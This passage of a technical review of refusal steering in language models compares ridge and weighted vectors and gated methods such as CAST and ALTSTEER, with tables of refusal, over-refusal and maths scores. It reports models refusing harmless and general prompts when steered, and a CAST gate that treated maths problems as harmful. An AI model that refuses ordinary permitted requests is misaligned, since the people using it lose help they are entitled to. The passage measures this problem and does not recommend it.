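| Broad, mean difference | 58.8 | 92 | 94.9 | 74.7 |
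| Broad, ridge | 67.1 | 87 | 90.9 | 70.8 |
| Broad, weighted mean | 33.7 | 84 | 94.3 | 71.4 |
| Broad, weighted ridge | 23.8 | 99 | 96.1 | 67.7 |

The weighted ridge vector from the broad set reduced political refusals the most and left refusals of harmful requests at 99%. It also caused the largest drop in engineering scores, 9 points, though scores on health questions and GSM8K barely changed.

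The covariance adjustment alone did not produce this result. On the broad set, the unweighted ridge vector did worse than the plain mean difference in every column. This may be because the researchers fixed λ at 0.01 instead of scaling it to the variance of the model's activations, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

The researchers attribute the weighted vectors' success on the broad set to centring the activations on the average for neutral prompts, but the weights and the number of layers are more likely explanations. In their formulas, that average cancels when they subtract one mean from the other, so in the ridge version it could matter only through the covariance. The search also applied the best vector at 16 layers and the unweighted ones at only four.

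The specificity did not carry over to smaller models. In two 4B Qwen models, the weighted ridge vector reduced political refusals to about a third, but refusals of harmful requests also fell, from 98% to 78% in one and from 99% to 55% in the other. The researchers suspect that small models represent different kinds of refusal in much the same way.

They also added the 80B model's weighted ridge vector to increase refusals, which is closer to the usual aim of refusal steering. Refusals of questions about world politics rose from 25% to nearly 50% with little effect on 100 general prompts, and to 72% with a modest effect. Pushing the refusal rate towards 100% made the model refuse most general prompts too. They did not repeat this with a plain mean difference, so it is unclear whether the adjustment made the vector more specific when used to increase refusals.

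### Steering only flagged requests

Even a vector with serious side effects does no harm to a request on which nobody uses it. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which computes two vectors. A behaviour vector v makes the model refuse, and a condition vector c helps to decide when to add it:

h' = h + g·αv, where g = 1 if the request meets the condition and 0 otherwise

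The behaviour vector comes from combining 100 everyday instructions with 100 openings of refusals or compliant replies and recording activations on the openings. The condition vector comes from contrasting 4,050 harmful prompts with everyday instructions, using activations averaged over all tokens of each prompt. Both vectors are first principal components instead of mean differences. A search then picks the layer and threshold at which the condition best separates the two sets of prompts, and whether to steer above or below that threshold. Once a request triggers the condition, the model adds the behaviour vector for the rest of the reply.

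In one example, constant steering made the small chat model Qwen 1.5 1.8B refuse to name two countries that use the euro. With the condition added, the model answered, although it listed the European Union as the first country. Operators can also combine conditions, such as refusing hate speech or adult content, or reverse one so that the model refuses everything except legal questions.

A gate controls only when the vector is applied, so a harmless request that it flags by mistake is still steered towards refusal at full strength. *PatchBench* (2026) uses the same refusal vector and strength for constant steering and for CAST, so any difference between the two comes from the gate.

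Such mistakes can be systematic. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST reduced accuracy on GSM8K and the harder MATH to 0% in every model tested, because the gate treated mathematics problems as harmful. CAST scores a prompt by the cosine similarity between its activation h and the projection of h onto c, which equals |cos(h, c)|. In Llama 3.1 8B, the gate opened when this score fell below a threshold, so any request that had little in common with c could trigger it. Mathematics problems may have done so because they resemble neither the harmful prompts nor the everyday instructions that the gate was trained to separate.

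### What a detector's mistakes cost

Suppose a detector flags a share s of harmful requests and a share f of harmless ones. If the flagged requests are typical of their groups, then

refusal = (1 − s)R₀ + sR₁

over-refusal = (1 − f)O₀ + fO₁

where R₀ and O₀ are the rates without steering and R₁ and O₁ the rates with constant steering. With the WildGuard rates for Phi-3 Mini at a clamp of 12 (58.3% to 96.0% for harmful prompts, 6.0% to 68.4% for harmless ones), a detector that caught 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones would give 88.5% refusal and 9.1% over-refusal. The second figure is probably optimistic, because the harmless requests that a detector flags tend to look dangerous, and the model may be more likely to refuse those when steered.

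O'Brien and colleagues tried this in an appendix, with the WildGuard classifier as the detector. Prompts it labelled safe bypassed the SAE, which also avoided reconstruction error. Refusal of harmful WildGuard prompts rose by 27.6 points, compared with 37.7 under constant steering, and most of the damage to other measures disappeared. The team attributes the 10-point difference to harmful prompts that the classifier labelled safe. By the formula above, the classifier would have caught about 73% of the harmful prompts. Its developers also made the test set, so it might miss a larger share of unfamiliar harmful requests.

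Making a detector stricter reduces false alarms but limits what steering can achieve. In experiments on toxic text, *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) found that a restrictive CAST gate left much of the toxicity in place however strong the steering was, because the gate didn't apply any steering in most cases.

If a detector were perfect, an operator could skip steering and return a standard refusal to every flagged request. Steering is more useful when the operator wants to shape the refusal or when the detector is unsure, which is why O'Brien and colleagues suggest using it on borderline prompts.

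### Refusals with an alternative

ALTSTEER, by Kwon and colleagues, combines a gate with two steering vectors. One is their contrast between refused and answered harmful prompts, and the other represents refusals that explain themselves and suggest something safe. The first vector also serves as the detector. At each of the model's L layers, the method measures the cosine similarity between the last prompt token's activation and that layer's refusal vector, then averages:

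s(x) = (1/L) × sum over layers of cos(h, r)

It steers if s(x) is above zero. The refusal vector starts strong and fades during the reply, while the alternative vector grows. With i as the number of tokens generated and T = 512 as the maximum:

refusal strength = a(1 − √(i/T))

alternative strength = b(1 + √(i/T))

In Llama 3.1 8B, a is 1.5 and b is 1.0, so at token 128 the strengths are 0.75 and 1.5. The reply should therefore start with a refusal and then offer something helpful.

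The gate avoided CAST's problem with mathematics. The table also includes SafeSwitch, an earlier method that uses a trained probe as its detector. All figures are percentages:

| Model and method | XSTest safe prompts answered | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no steering | 93.6 | 31.8 | 74.6 |
| CAST | 87.6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8 | 34.8 | 73.8 |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6 | 32.2 | 74.3 |
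| Qwen 2.5 7B, no steering | 96.8 | 47.2 | 82.9 |
| CAST | 93.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| SafeSwitch | 74.4 | 43.6 | 82.1 |
| ALTSTEER | 95.2 | 48.0 | 83.2 |

SafeSwitch did well on mathematics but caused the most over-refusal, so a gate needs testing on both ordinary tasks and safe requests that sound dangerous. ALTSTEER's good scores mostly reflect how rarely it steered on harmless prompts, so they don't show that its vectors are harmless.

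ALTSTEER did not make the models refuse more often. Across four sets of harmful prompts, Llama's average refusal rate went from about 85% to 84%. This follows from the design of the gate, which responds to signs that the model is already likely to refuse. The gate is therefore most likely to miss harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones that most need steering.

ALTSTEER raised the share of Llama's replies that offered an alternative or explanation from 24.5% to 74.6%. Among these, the share that also contained harmful information rose from 8.6% to 18.0%, but the share of all replies that offered a safe alternative still rose from 22.4% to 61.1%. With the alternative vector alone, 24.9% of the alternatives contained harmful information, so the refusal vector helped keep them safe. ALTSTEER brought no improvement on Qwen, which already offered alternatives in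 about 90% of its replies.

Kwon and colleagues describe zero as a threshold that needs no tuning, but nothing guarantees that it lies between the two groups. In the earlier two-number example, the harmful and harmless averages both had positive projections onto the mean difference (7.8 and 2.8), so a threshold of zero would flag both. It worked in these two models, but small changes had large effects:

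| Threshold | Llama, harmful prompts flagged | Llama, flagged prompts that were harmful | Qwen, harmful prompts flagged | Qwen, flagged prompts that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 96.7% | 64.7% | 96.7% | 41.1% |
| 0 | 76.5% | 95.9% | 80.6% | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 67.4% | 100% | 59.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 56.3% | 100% | 1.0% | 100% |

Averaging over layers also mattered, since a gate that used only Qwen's steering layer flagged nearly every prompt, harmful or not. Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. Llama's gate flagged 93.0% of harmful requests on their own and 89.5% when a harmless exchange on a related topic came first.

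The share of flagged prompts that are harmful also depends on how common harmful requests are. Harmful requests made up about 39% of the test prompts, and Llama's figures imply that the gate wrongly flagged about 2% of the harmless prompts. If only 10 of every 1,000 requests were harmful, the same gate would catch about 8 of them and flag about 21 harmless requests.
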